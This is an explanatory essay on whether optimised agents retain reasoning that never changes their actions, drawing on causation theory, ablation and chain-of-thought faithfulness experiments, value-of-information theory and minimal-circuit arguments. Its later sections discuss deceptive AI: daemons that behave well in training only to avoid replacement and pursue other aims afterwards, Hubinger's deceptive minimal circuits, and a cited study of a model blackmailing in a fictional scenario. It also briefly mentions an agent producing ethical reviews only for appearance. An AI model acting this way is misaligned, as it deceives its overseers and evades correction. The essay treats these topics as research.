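# Would an optimising agent keep reasoning that never affects its actions?

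## What does it mean for reasoning to make no difference to what an agent does?

An agent's reasoning is idle if the agent would act the same without it, at least over some stated range of situations. People often reason idly, for instance when they go over the merits of a purchase they have already decided to make. Idle reasoning is more puzzling in an optimised agent, such as an animal with a long evolutionary history or a heavily trained computer program. Reasoning takes time and energy, so one might expect optimisation to remove reasoning that brings no benefit. Moral reasoning is of special interest because an agent might work out whether an act is wrong and then do what it was going to do anyway.

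Suppose a haulage firm uses a program, the scheduler, to handle its bookings. Before accepting each job, the scheduler considers who might be harmed and judges whether the job is morally right. So far it has accepted all ten thousand jobs on offer, including three hundred that it judged wrong.

### Removing the reasoning

That record suggests that the moral reasoning does nothing, but does not prove it. The program might need a verdict, whatever it is, before it can book anything. Without the moral step, the scheduler would then book nothing. To find out, someone has to remove the reasoning, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the bookings change.

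Let $S$ be a range of situations, $a(s)$ what the agent does in situation $s$, and $a_{-R}(s)$ what it would do in that situation without the reasoning $R$. Then $R$ is idle over $S$ if $a_{-R}(s) = a(s)$ for every $s$ in $S$.

The philosopher David Lewis took a cause to be "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts. In Lewis's comparison, the past stays fixed up to just before the change. Suppose the word "chemicals" in an order sets off a long bout of moral reasoning and also, by a separate rule, an afternoon slot. Long reasoning and afternoon slots then go together, but Lewis disallowed inferring backward that, without the reasoning, the order must have been an ordinary one and would have gone out in the morning. The order would still contain "chemicals"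 and still get an afternoon slot, so the reasoning makes no difference to the slot.

Many agents, including language models, act partly at random. For these agents, we have to compare the probability of each action with and without the reasoning. Lewis made the same amendment for causes that only raise the chance of their effects. We also have to define what counts as an action. If the moral step delays every booking by two seconds, and delay counts, then hardly any reasoning is idle. It is better to treat the choice of jobs as the action and the delay as a disadvantage of the moral step.

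### Four cases

Small changes to the scheduler's wiring produce quite different kinds of idleness.

Reasoning that can change what an agent does may still have no effect on a particular occasion. If a delivery agent blocks any job it judges to be wrong, and it judges a load of school textbooks to be acceptable, the van goes out as it would have without the moral reasoning. Most checking is like this. A pilot who finds nothing wrong on her checklist takes off just as she would have without it, but the checklist is still useful because she would have stayed on the ground if she had found a fault.

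Now suppose the verdict can block only shipments of live animals, and no such shipment came up while engineers were training the scheduler. The reasoning is then *idle in training*, meaning that it had no effect on action in any training situation but might have one elsewhere, such as when a customer wants to ship a horse. Anyone marking the scheduler's decisions during training would have given the same marks with or without the moral step.

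Alternatively, the moral step writes its verdict to a file that no other part of the program opens. This reasoning has no effect *in any situation*. Trial runs alone can't establish this, because the next one might be an exception. One has to read the code and confirm that the file can't affect the bookings.

Reasoning can also be *redundant*. Suppose the moral step's verdict blocks shipments of stolen goods, and the firm separately runs a legal filter that blocks the same shipments. The stolen goods leave the depot only if both are removed. Removing the moral step alone changes nothing, so it passes the test for idleness, yet it may well be what stopped a given shipment. Lewis gave the example of two assassins. One shoots and kills a dictator, while the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. Her shot killed the dictator, even though the other assassin would have killed him if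 she hadn't fired.

### Why the range of situations matters

Whether reasoning is idle depends on the range of situations considered, so a claim that it "does nothing" is incomplete unless it specifies that range. The same moral step can be idle over Tuesday's job and over ten thousand training jobs, but far from idle over the jobs the firm will receive next year. Widening the range can turn idle reasoning into effective reasoning but never the reverse, because a single situation in which the reasoning changes the action is enough to make it effective.

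Whether reasoning is idle also depends on the period considered. If an auditor reads the scheduler's file of verdicts every December and reprograms the scheduler accordingly, the verdicts don't affect its actions within any one working day, but they do over a decade.

### Stopping, losing and being unable

Idle reasoning may disappear because the agent drops it. The scheduler might keep statistics on itself, find that the moral step has taken more than five hours and never altered a booking, and switch it off. Something outside the agent may also remove the reasoning. An engineer might find the step in the code and delete it on purpose. Or an engineer might test fifty slightly different schedulers, keep the fastest, make variations on those, and after some rounds have a scheduler with no moral step, without anyone having thought about the step. This second case is an example of *selection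 pressure*, the tendency of a process such as evolution or training to favour variants that score better. *Pruning* means the loss of a computation by any of these routes.

An agent's choices depend on what it wants and what it knows about itself, so a scheduler that valued moral enquiry for its own sake could continue it indefinitely. Under selection, however, the agent's wants matter only through their effect on its score, and reasoning can survive simply because no variant without it ever appears.

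An agent may lose the capacity for a kind of reasoning, or keep the capacity but stop using it. A scheduler whose moral step is switched off can still judge a job if someone switches the step back on, but it loses that capacity if the code for the step is removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but is in no position to serve now. Abilities also vary in the range of circumstances in which they can be used, so a player who can serve only in still air has a narrower ability than one who can also serve in wind.

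If a scheduler never raises moral questions, an observer who sees only that behaviour cannot tell whether it has lost the capacity to do so. Switching off the moral reasoning step saves its running time at once, but the underlying capacity may survive because other tasks use it, such as predicting which customers will complain.

### Where a language model does its reasoning

Most of the experimental evidence comes from neural networks. A *neural network* is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. It takes an input coded as numbers and passes it through layers of fairly simple arithmetic to produce an output. The usual method for setting the parameters is *gradient descent*. A computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce that error, changes them all slightly, and repeats this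 many times. In *reinforcement learning*, the training procedure scores what the network does and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. With an *outcome reward*, the score depends only on the final answer or result, not on the reasoning that came before it.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass* and yields one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again. During the pass, each layer adds to a running total, and the network computes the probabilities from the final total. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

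A *chain of thought* is the working that a language model writes out before its answer. Such a model can reason both within its forward passes, in numbers that no user sees, and in the written text, where each token becomes input to later passes. If the scheduler were a language model, its moral reasoning might be in either place or in both, and no single test covers the two.

### Removing an internal component

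Researchers can test whether one part of a network affects its final output by overriding that part's output, letting the rest run, and comparing the result with the original. They call this ablation, or knockout. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer a brain region's function from what goes wrong after it is damaged.

To remove a component, researchers replace its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a given component. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that zeroing may introduce disruptions that do not occur naturally in the model. An idle component could then look important because zeroing its output disrupted the model.

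Ablation can also make an important component look idle. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated layers one at a time in a seven-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. Later layers made up for much of the loss by changing their output. This compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's preferred token.

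Their toy model shows that removing a component can leave the output unchanged either because the component is idle or because it is redundant. The component passes on its input, so $x = u$, and the final output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ comes from a later part. The component is idle if $f = -x$, because the later part erases whatever the component writes and $y$ is zero with or without it. The component is redundant if $f$ is zero while it works and equals $u$ once it is removed, because the later part then repairs the loss and $y = u$ in both conditions. Removing the later part as well distinguishes the two circuits, since $y$ stays at zero in the erasing circuit but falls from $u$ to zero in the repairing one.

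In real models, the "repair" may come from reduced opposition to the signal rather than a reserve that switches on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied true-or-false judgements in four open models, and gradually reduced a key signal that earlier work had deleted. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those, 52 were "counterweights", the paper's term for units that oppose the signal more strongly as it grows. Weakening the signal reduces their opposition, which from outside looks like a backup switching on. If this is right, a small drop after ablation is poor evidence that a second process could have produced the answer alone. Zeroing and averaging would also remove different amounts of the signal, making their results hard to compare.

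### Cutting the written reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the *truncation test* to chains of thought. They cut a model's chain after each sentence, made it answer from what was left, and counted how often the answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. Where the answers match, the remaining sentences came after the conclusion was fixed, and they call such reasoning post-hoc. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use the same procedure on recent reasoning models and also track the model's confidence at each cut, from no working to the full chain. They call steps epiphenomenal when the answer's probability no longer moves after them.

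If the answer stays the same without the missing text, that text made no difference to the answer on that occasion. It might still matter on another run. A recheck of a correct result, for example, might catch an error next time, as the pilot's checklist might. The model may also do the same reasoning silently in the forward passes that produce the forced answer, so text that seems idle could instead be redundant.

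For the same reason, the test may partly measure how good the model is at the task. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes a replication by Bentham and colleagues (2024) in which the truncation-style measure tracked accuracy closely ($R^2 = 0.74$) once it was corrected for a model's habit of favouring particular answer letters. Scalena and colleagues guard against this confound by dropping every run in which the model was right with no working, so their findings concern problems on which writing something down helped.

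### Replacing the written reasoning

An experimenter can also alter the reasoning or replace it with other text. In different versions of the test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or, most drastically, replaced all of it with rows of dots. *CASE* (2026) also replaces the reasoning with dots. It scores a model by the proportion of 500 answers that change as a result, and treats a higher proportion as a sign that the model relies on its reasoning.

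Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that filler dots did not improve their model's accuracy, so replacing written reasoning with dots seemed equivalent to removing the reasoning. That no longer holds for larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, a large open model, small systems of equations to solve without written working. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when meaningless filler was placed between the question and the answer. The researchers could read the intermediate values from the network's internal state at the filler positions, and transplanting that state from one problem to another often changed the answer. If a model's answer stays the same when dots replace its written reasoning, the model may still have done the reasoning internally.

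Smaller edits have a different weakness because the model can undo them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely matters, because the model recovers the answer from the other steps. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that a deleted idea often reappears a few sentences later. They also inserted sentences meant to discourage a model from blackmail in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other runs had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So an edit that changes nothing may only show that the model ignored text from outside that run. For deletions, Macar and colleagues repeatedly regenerate the rest of the reasoning until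 the idea stays out, and only then compare the outcomes.

A model might also notice the tampering and behave differently because of it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could detect changes to their reasoning, and warned them that someone might have altered it. The models did only modestly better than chance, and often no better, even when half the chain was missing, so suspicion is probably a minor source of error for them. The leading closed models could be better at it, but Napa and colleagues could not test them because the developers do not let outsiders supply the reasoning.

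## Would a rational agent choose to think thoughts that cannot change its choice?

Some agents can choose what they think about. A person can stop going over a purchase, and the scheduler could decide before each booking whether to run its moral step. Decision theory treats this as a choice like any other. Thinking uses time and other resources, and its benefit is the better action it may lead to. If it cannot lead to a different action, it has no benefit, so a rational agent skips it. A rational agent will still do plenty of reasoning that doesn't change its choice, mainly because it can't tell in advance which thoughts will change it.

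### The value of information

The theory began with evidence from outside, such as the result of an experiment. Suppose the worth $u(a,h)$ of an act $a$ depends on which hypothesis $h$ is true. An agent that chooses now can expect at best

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h).$$

If it first learns a finding $e$, it can pick the best act in light of that finding. Averaging over the possible findings, it can expect

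$$V_{\text{learn}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid e)\,u(a,h).$$

The *value of information* is $V_{\text{learn}} - V_{\text{now}}$. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes an investor choosing between a bond that yields 1 for certain and a stock that yields 3 with probability 2/3 and loses 4 otherwise. The stock yields 2/3 on average, so the investor buys the bond and gets 1. An investor who could learn the stock's outcome first would buy the stock if it were going to yield 3 and the bond otherwise, for an average of 7/3, so the information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. If the bond yielded 5, the information would be worth nothing, because the bond would be the better purchase either way.

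In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the value of information is never negative when learning is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Hosiasson, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Let $f(a,e) = \sum_h P(h)P(e\mid h)u(a,h)$. By Bayes's theorem,

$$V_{\text{learn}} = \sum_e \max_a f(a,e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e f(a,e) = V_{\text{now}}.$$

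On the left, the agent can choose a different act for each finding, and on the right it must use one act for all of them. Choosing separately can't do worse, since the agent can still choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal when one act is best for every finding.

Learning must not use up anything the agent needs. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusions from what it learns and to act on them.

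Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An evidential reasoner leaves the second box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. Skyrms supposes that the predictor offers a peek inside the closed box, and that she predicts just as well for people who get this offer. The evidential reasoner refuses, because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which would be a sign that the million is missing. So it avoids free information because the information would change its choice. The theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about.

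If an idle thought has no downside, its net value is zero, and a rational agent may think it or skip it. But the agent can't keep thinking such thoughts forever. Skyrms points out that an agent that always gathered more free information before acting would never act.

### From observations to computations

When the scheduler checks whether a job is wrong, it uses only the data it already has. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from this, because it would already see every consequence of its beliefs, but ordinary agents do gain. Halpern and Pass imagine someone who wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. The answer follows from the number alone, but for a large number many people would sensibly pass.

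Skyrms shows that Good's proof extends to pure thinking if the agent's present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to have afterwards. The result of the thinking must therefore be uncertain beforehand, because a scheduler would gain no information by deriving a result it already had.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a method for controlling a program's reasoning. In the notation of Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of their work, the *value of computation* for a stretch of thinking $S$ is

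$$V(S) = \Delta(S) - TC(|S|),$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the improvement in the chosen action and $TC(|S|)$ is the cost of the time taken. The agent has to work with an estimate of $\Delta(S)$, since it hasn't done the thinking yet. It keeps running the computation with the highest expected value until none is positive, and then acts. A computation can fail this test by costing more than it gains or by being unable to make any difference.

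Russell (2013) applied the method to the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*. The program ignored a position if no change in its estimated value could alter which move looked best. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep and judged positions the same way. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with the other program's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program is better, but skipping useless computation clearly saved a lot of work.

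An agent can't identify the useful questions by choosing the most uncertain ones. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that an agent which always chooses the most informative computation can do arbitrarily badly. In the proof, one computation settles an even-odds question on which almost nothing depends, and another settles a more predictable question with high stakes. The agent chooses the first because it yields more information, even though the second is worth more. Similarly, whether a job is wrong might be the most uncertain question the scheduler ever faces, but answering it could still be worth nothing to the scheduler.

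### The scheduler's sums

Suppose that taking a job is worth 100 to the scheduler, declining it is worth 90, and considering whether the job is wrong lowers the total by 0.5. If the answer doesn't affect anything the scheduler values, taking the job is worth 100 either way. Considering the question then has a net value of −0.5, so the scheduler should book the job without asking.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that thinking about who might be harmed will reveal a coming complaint, which would cut the job's value to 40. Without thinking, the scheduler takes the job, for an expected value of $0.98 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 40 = 98.8$. If it thinks first, it declines in the bad case, and the expected value is $0.98 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 90 = 99.8$. Thinking raises the expected value by 1.0, for a net gain of 0.5. When the risk is low, the increase is 50 times the chance of a complaint, so thinking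 breaks even at a 1% chance.

The complaint has to be serious enough to change the choice. If it cut the job's worth only to 92, finding it would gain the scheduler nothing, however common such complaints were, because 92 is still more than 90. The thinking also has to be reliable. If it found only half of the complaints, the gain at a 2% risk would fall to 0.5 and the scheduler would just break even.

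The scheduler in this example still doesn't care whether the job is wrong. It considers the moral question because doing so may turn up a complaint, and it would ask "who will complain?" instead if that served the same purpose for less than 0.5.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that an optimal agent's expected number of thinking steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. With a 2% risk, perfect information about complaints is worth 1.0 to the scheduler, so it should take an average of no more than two steps per job, at a cost of 0.5 each. If no finding could change its choice, the limit is zero.

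An optimal agent can go well past this limit on a particular occasion. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, though the agent doesn't know which. The agent can run simulations of the second option, each of which takes little computation. If successes and failures keep cancelling out, its beliefs return to where they started and it should run another simulation. It may end up using more computation than the decision was worth.

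### Thoughts that turn out to be idle

When the risk is 2%, the scheduler is right to think about every job, even though the thinking changes nothing 98% of the time. Like the pilot with her checklist, it can't know beforehand which occasions will matter.

The scheduler can learn from experience. Suppose it starts by treating every complaint rate as equally likely. After $n$ jobs without a complaint, its estimate of the risk on the next job is $1/(n+2)$, which falls to the break-even level of 1% after 98 jobs. After ten thousand jobs, another round of thinking would gain about 0.005 and still lose 0.5. A rational scheduler would have stopped the extra thinking long before then, at least for the kinds of jobs it had seen, since ten thousand loads of ordinary freight are weak evidence about the risk of a complaint the first time it schedules a horse.

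A step that looks worthless by itself may also be needed for a later one. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret number, so a simple calculation of their value gives zero. But they cut the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, which may make the safe feasible to open. Hay and colleagues find that an agent which looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because changing its choice often takes several computations. Tuisov therefore counts everything a step makes possible later as part of its value, and has the agent stop only when no available step is worth the resources it uses. The scheduler might gain nothing from working out who lives along a route until it asks which of them would object to the noise.

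### Deciding what to think about

Deciding whether a thought is worth having also takes thought, as does deciding whether to make that decision, and so on. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life we stop at some finite level, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, follows the regress through infinitely many levels and arrives at a consistent model of how the agent sees its options, including every way of refining its view of them. The agent picks the option that seems best. So there is no contradiction in a limited agent choosing its way of thinking optimally, but making that choice may take a lot of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that three basic versions of the problem of choosing what to deliberate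 about are computationally hard.

Rough estimates of the value of information are often good enough in practice. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) studied programs that choose which measurements to make before acting. Using rough estimates greatly reduced computation and only slightly reduced the quality of the final decisions.

An agent can do better by keeping some idle reasoning if sorting useful thoughts from useless ones takes more effort than it saves. Suppose all the complaints come from one fifth of the scheduler's jobs, which each carry a 10% risk. If the scheduler could identify those jobs, it could skip the moral step on the rest and save an average of 0.4 per job. If identifying them takes more than 0.4 per job, the scheduler does better to run the moral step on every job, even though most of that thinking could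 never have changed a booking.

### Thinking that rarely pays

Some thinking is not aimed at any particular decision. Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a background process in which a language model repeatedly draws two random items from memory and looks for a connection, and a critic keeps the few interesting results. Almost all the combinations would be useless. Gwern did not test this in an experiment, but guesses by analogy with human thought that such a system might cost up to twenty times as much to run as one that only answers questions.

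The same calculation applies to daydreams. If each uses resources worth 0.5 and one in ten thousand produces something useful, daydreaming is worthwhile when the average useful result is worth more than 5,000. The search is also hard to narrow, because the most valuable connections may be between subjects that seem unrelated. Gwern adds that a pair of subjects that produced nothing useful may be worth trying again after the system has learned more.

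A rational agent could therefore spend much of its time on thoughts that turn out not to change its choice, and some of them might be about morality. But it has no reason to think about a subject if it can easily tell that doing so won't change its choice.

### Rewards for the thinking itself

So far, thinking has mattered only through the choice it leads to. Tuisov's framework explicitly excludes cases in which an internal step itself affects the world or the agent's utility. Suppose customers pay an extra 1 for each job that comes with a written ethical review. Each review then gains the scheduler a net 0.5, even if it never changes a booking. But if customers see only the document, the scheduler has reason to produce it with as little effort as possible, perhaps without judging the job at all.

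Observers can also penalise an agent for thinking. Skyrms describes a guessing game in which anyone who tries to randomise their choice, even mentally, is caught and shot. A developer can impose a milder penalty by marking a language model down for long reasoning.

A scheduler that valued moral enquiry for its own sake, at 0.6 per job, would make a net gain of 0.1 each time. Decision theory allows this, since an agent can value anything, including its own thoughts. The case against idle thought therefore applies to agents that care only about results.

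### Curiosity as a means

An agent that cares only about results would still study whatever it expects to improve them, according to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article defending the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, he considers an agent that wants only to make paperclips. A critic might say that, without pure curiosity, this agent would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind more curious rivals. This objection assumes that studying electromagnetism eventually leads to more paperclips. An agent that understood this at least as well as the critic would study electromagnetism to make more paperclips.

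The same argument implies that the agent would not study subjects it has good reason to think won't help it make paperclips, even as a long shot. It has no interest in knowledge for its own sake. It might still sample unfamiliar subjects in case one proves useful.

The answer depends on how well the agent can predict which research will be useful. Yudkowsky's argument is about an agent that judges this at least as well as we do. A less capable agent might neglect a subject that would have been useful, so a liking for knowledge could help it get what it wants. Evolution or training might favour such a liking for that reason, and the agent would then also spend time on subjects that never prove useful.

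## Would the smallest or fastest program for a task contain reasoning that does nothing?

Selection pressure compares whole programs, whereas an agent that chooses its own thoughts can weigh them one at a time. This pressure often favours small or fast programs. Suppose it worked perfectly and picked the smallest or fastest of all the programs that do a task equally well. If size means the number of gates in a circuit, the smallest circuit has no gate that is idle throughout the task. If size means the length of the program's text, the shortest program may do some idle reasoning on every job, because leaving a thought in can take less text than adding an exception to skip it.

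### The smallest circuit

In *Open question* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", an unwanted agent with aims of its own. A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes a simple function, such as "and" or "not", of one or two bits. Its size is the number of gates. A search for programs that predicted well in the past might turn up a daemon that predicts well only because it has realised that good predictors survive. In new conditions, it might use its predictions to pursue its own aims instead.

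Suppose the scheduler wants to control the depot eventually. Before each job, it works out that poor bookings would get it replaced, concludes that it should book well, and does so. Christiano's intuition is that a smaller circuit could start from "yes, book well" and skip the reasoning. That circuit would also be unable to decide to book badly. The strategic reasoning does have a function, since the scheduler needs a verdict before it books anything, but the verdict is always the same, so a fixed "yes" can replace the reasoning.

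For individual gates, the intuition is easy to prove. Let $S$ be the situations in which the circuit must give the right answer. Suppose that fixing one gate's output at 0, or at 1, leaves all the answers over $S$ unchanged. Then replacing the gate with that constant gives a working circuit with one fewer gate, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

The proof also excludes redundant reasoning. If the moral step and the legal filter block the same stolen goods, the smallest circuit contains only one of them. If $S$ covers only the training situations, and these include no shipments of live animals, the smallest circuit has no gates that serve only to judge them, even if the firm will need those judgements next year.

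But a circuit runs every gate on every input, so gates that matter for one input in a hundred also run on the other ninety-nine. Measuring size by the number of gates doesn't penalise those extra runs. An agent might also be spread across gates that all do something useful. Removing any one of them would then make the circuit fail at its task, although a completely different circuit might be smaller.

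Christiano's second argument draws on the researcher Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* If the daemon solves the problem, part of its computation produces the solution, and that part alone should make a smaller circuit. Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune and simulates an alien civilisation to ask for a design. The aliens' rocket might reach Neptune but carry robots that serve the aliens. If the agent can see everything the aliens know about rockets, it should ignore their advice and design its own rocket. In Taylor's model, the aliens' advice helps only when they know facts that the agent can't see, which is odd because the agent is running the simulation.

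### Why the general claim is hard to prove

Christiano names two difficulties. The first is that words like "daemon" and "optimisation" are vague. One commenter tried defining a daemon as a circuit that optimises more than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a chess player who blunders at random. Memorising the blunders would take extra gates, so the smallest adequate circuit leaves them out and plays better than the person it predicts. It would count as a daemon under this definition, even though it has no unnecessary gates.

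Different parts of a computation can also be hard to separate. Another commenter considered a neural network agent, part of which checks whether an input could have come from training. On training inputs, that part would still add something like noise to the output, so removing it would change the results slightly. This makes a given network hard to simplify, but it is weaker evidence against the original conjecture, which requires only that some smaller circuit exist, even if no one could produce it by removing parts of the network. The noisy part would belong in the smallest circuit only if no smaller circuit could be as accurate without it.

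In the extreme case of such tangling, a daemon might be cryptographically obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can understand how it works. No efficient procedure could then shrink the circuit, which rules out the most natural kind of proof, a method for shrinking any circuit that contains a daemon. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a related result, that no efficient method can reliably defend circuits of realistic size against hidden triggers.

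Obfuscation makes the smaller circuit hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exists. Scrambling normally adds gates, so the smallest circuit is unlikely to be scrambled. Even without obfuscation, Ilango, Loff and Oliveira proved in 2020 that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard for circuits with several outputs (cited in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, 2025), so there is probably no fast general method. Real selection will therefore usually stop at a larger circuit, which may contain idle parts.

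### Tasks that call for an agent

For some tasks, simulating an agent may be the smallest solution. One commenter imagined a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. If the opponent is clever, the circuit may have to simulate it, and then the smallest circuit contains an adversary, which is unsurprising because the task is to predict one. In a harder version, the opponent knows that the games will change after training, and plays the training games by simulating a different agent that looks for strategies whose best reply can be strongly countered. The smallest circuit contains this agent too, and someone using the circuit wins during training but loses afterwards.

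If no circuit with fewer gates can predict the moves, this example shows that the smallest circuit can contain an agent that works against its user. But the circuit's predictions depend on the agent's reasoning, so this isn't an example of reasoning that does nothing.

Another example, closer to idle reasoning, is the task of predicting what a person will say after thinking for $n$ steps, where $n$ varies from question to question up to some limit. A circuit that always simulates the maximum number of steps needs fewer gates than one that also picks out the result at step $n$. The simpler circuit still predicts correctly if, whenever the question might come from training, the person settles on an answer at once and sticks to it. The person can then use the remaining steps to think about something else, such as what to do when training is over.

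A reader objected that, in this case, simulating a single step would give the same answers with fewer gates. The example works better if some questions need all the steps. The circuit then needs the gates for every step, and on easier questions the simulated person can pass the answer along unchanged while thinking about anything. So the smallest circuit can often do reasoning that doesn't affect its answer, even though every gate is needed for some question. This assumes that the simulated person cooperates, and that turning off the spare steps would take more gates than it saved.

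### When the smallest circuit has to learn

In his 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, replied to the open question. He calls a model deceptive if, roughly, it behaves well in training only so that the training process will select it. Such a model has to spend time checking whether training is over, but Hubinger argues that even strong pressure for speed would not prevent deception, because the smallest circuit for some tasks may itself have to learn.

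The smallest circuit for a few tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples" may just store the answers. But a table of answers grows with each new task, while a learning algorithm stays about the same size. With enough tasks, the smallest circuit therefore searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the examples, and then runs it. Hubinger merges these tasks into one large task, in which the starting state determines which original task the circuit faces. The average score doesn't change, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score doesn't change either. If its search produces a deceptive policy on one of the original tasks, the circuit behaves deceptively on that part of the merged task.

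This can happen because the fastest way to search for a policy finds one that is easy to reach, which will often be a simple one. That policy is not generally the one that runs fastest.

Idle reasoning could arise the same way. The circuit might need all its gates to find and run policies, even if the policy it finds spends part of its time on a question that doesn't affect its actions. Searching for a policy that skips the question might take more gates than skipping it would save.

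A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so the proof works for any property, including "reasons idly". It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. The important assumptions are that the smallest circuit learns, and that what it learns is sometimes deceptive.

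Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited to what people can write. If pressure for efficiency removes superfluous reasoning, it should also remove the search and keep only the result. Hubinger replied with an example, the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are too many such functions to store the answers, he argued, and something like gradient descent is probably the fastest method. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would fail but still expected a set of good built-in rules to beat a general search.

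Hubinger's assumption is most plausible when the answer depends on examples that arrive only when the program runs, because no one can build the result of a search into the program before seeing the data. It is less plausible for a stable task, such as booking ordinary freight from one depot.

### Short programs and fast programs

A program, unlike a circuit, can run the same lines of code many times. Repeating them takes time but doesn't make the program longer, so short programs can contain useless reasoning that small circuits can't.

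Suppose the scheduler is a general reasoner that uses 1,200 operations per job, including 200 to consider whether the job is fair to rival firms, which never affects a booking. The code that generates this question also generates useful ones, such as whether anyone will be in to receive the goods, so an engineer can't delete it without losing those too. An exception that suppresses only the fairness question would make the program 30 bits longer.

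Pressure for speed favours adding the exception, because the scheduler then needs only 1,000 operations, but pressure for short programs favours leaving it out. A common way to express a preference for short programs is to give a program $p$ of length $|p|$ bits the weight $2^{-|p|}$, so that each additional bit halves its weight. The exception adds 30 bits, so the version without it, which still does the idle reasoning, has $2^{30}$ (about a billion) times the weight of the other.

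If reasoning that never affects the program's actions had its own code, deleting that code would make the program shorter and faster. Pressure for short programs therefore preserves such reasoning only when the code that produces it is also needed for something useful.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a weighting that takes running time into account as well. A *prior* is a set of weights given to programs before seeing how well they do. In *Exorcizing the speed prior* (2018), the researcher Abram Demski describes a simple version in which doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit. A program that runs for $t$ steps then has the weight

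$$2^{-|p|}/t = 2^{-(|p| + \log_2 t)}.$$

The speed prior would favour the program that keeps the scheduler's idle question. Cutting the operations from 1,200 to 1,000 saves only $\log_2(1200/1000) \approx 0.26$ bits, far less than the 30 bits the exception adds. The exception would be worthwhile only if the scheduler were spending all but a billionth of its time on the idle question. Schmidhuber's own definition, as given in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), is $2^{-2|p|}/t$, which favours short programs even more, so the exception counts as 60 bits.

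A developer could instead apply a fixed penalty for each operation. The exception would then be worthwhile at any penalty above $30/200 = 0.15$ bits per operation. So pressure for both short and fast programs can favour either including or omitting the exception, depending on how length and time are weighted.

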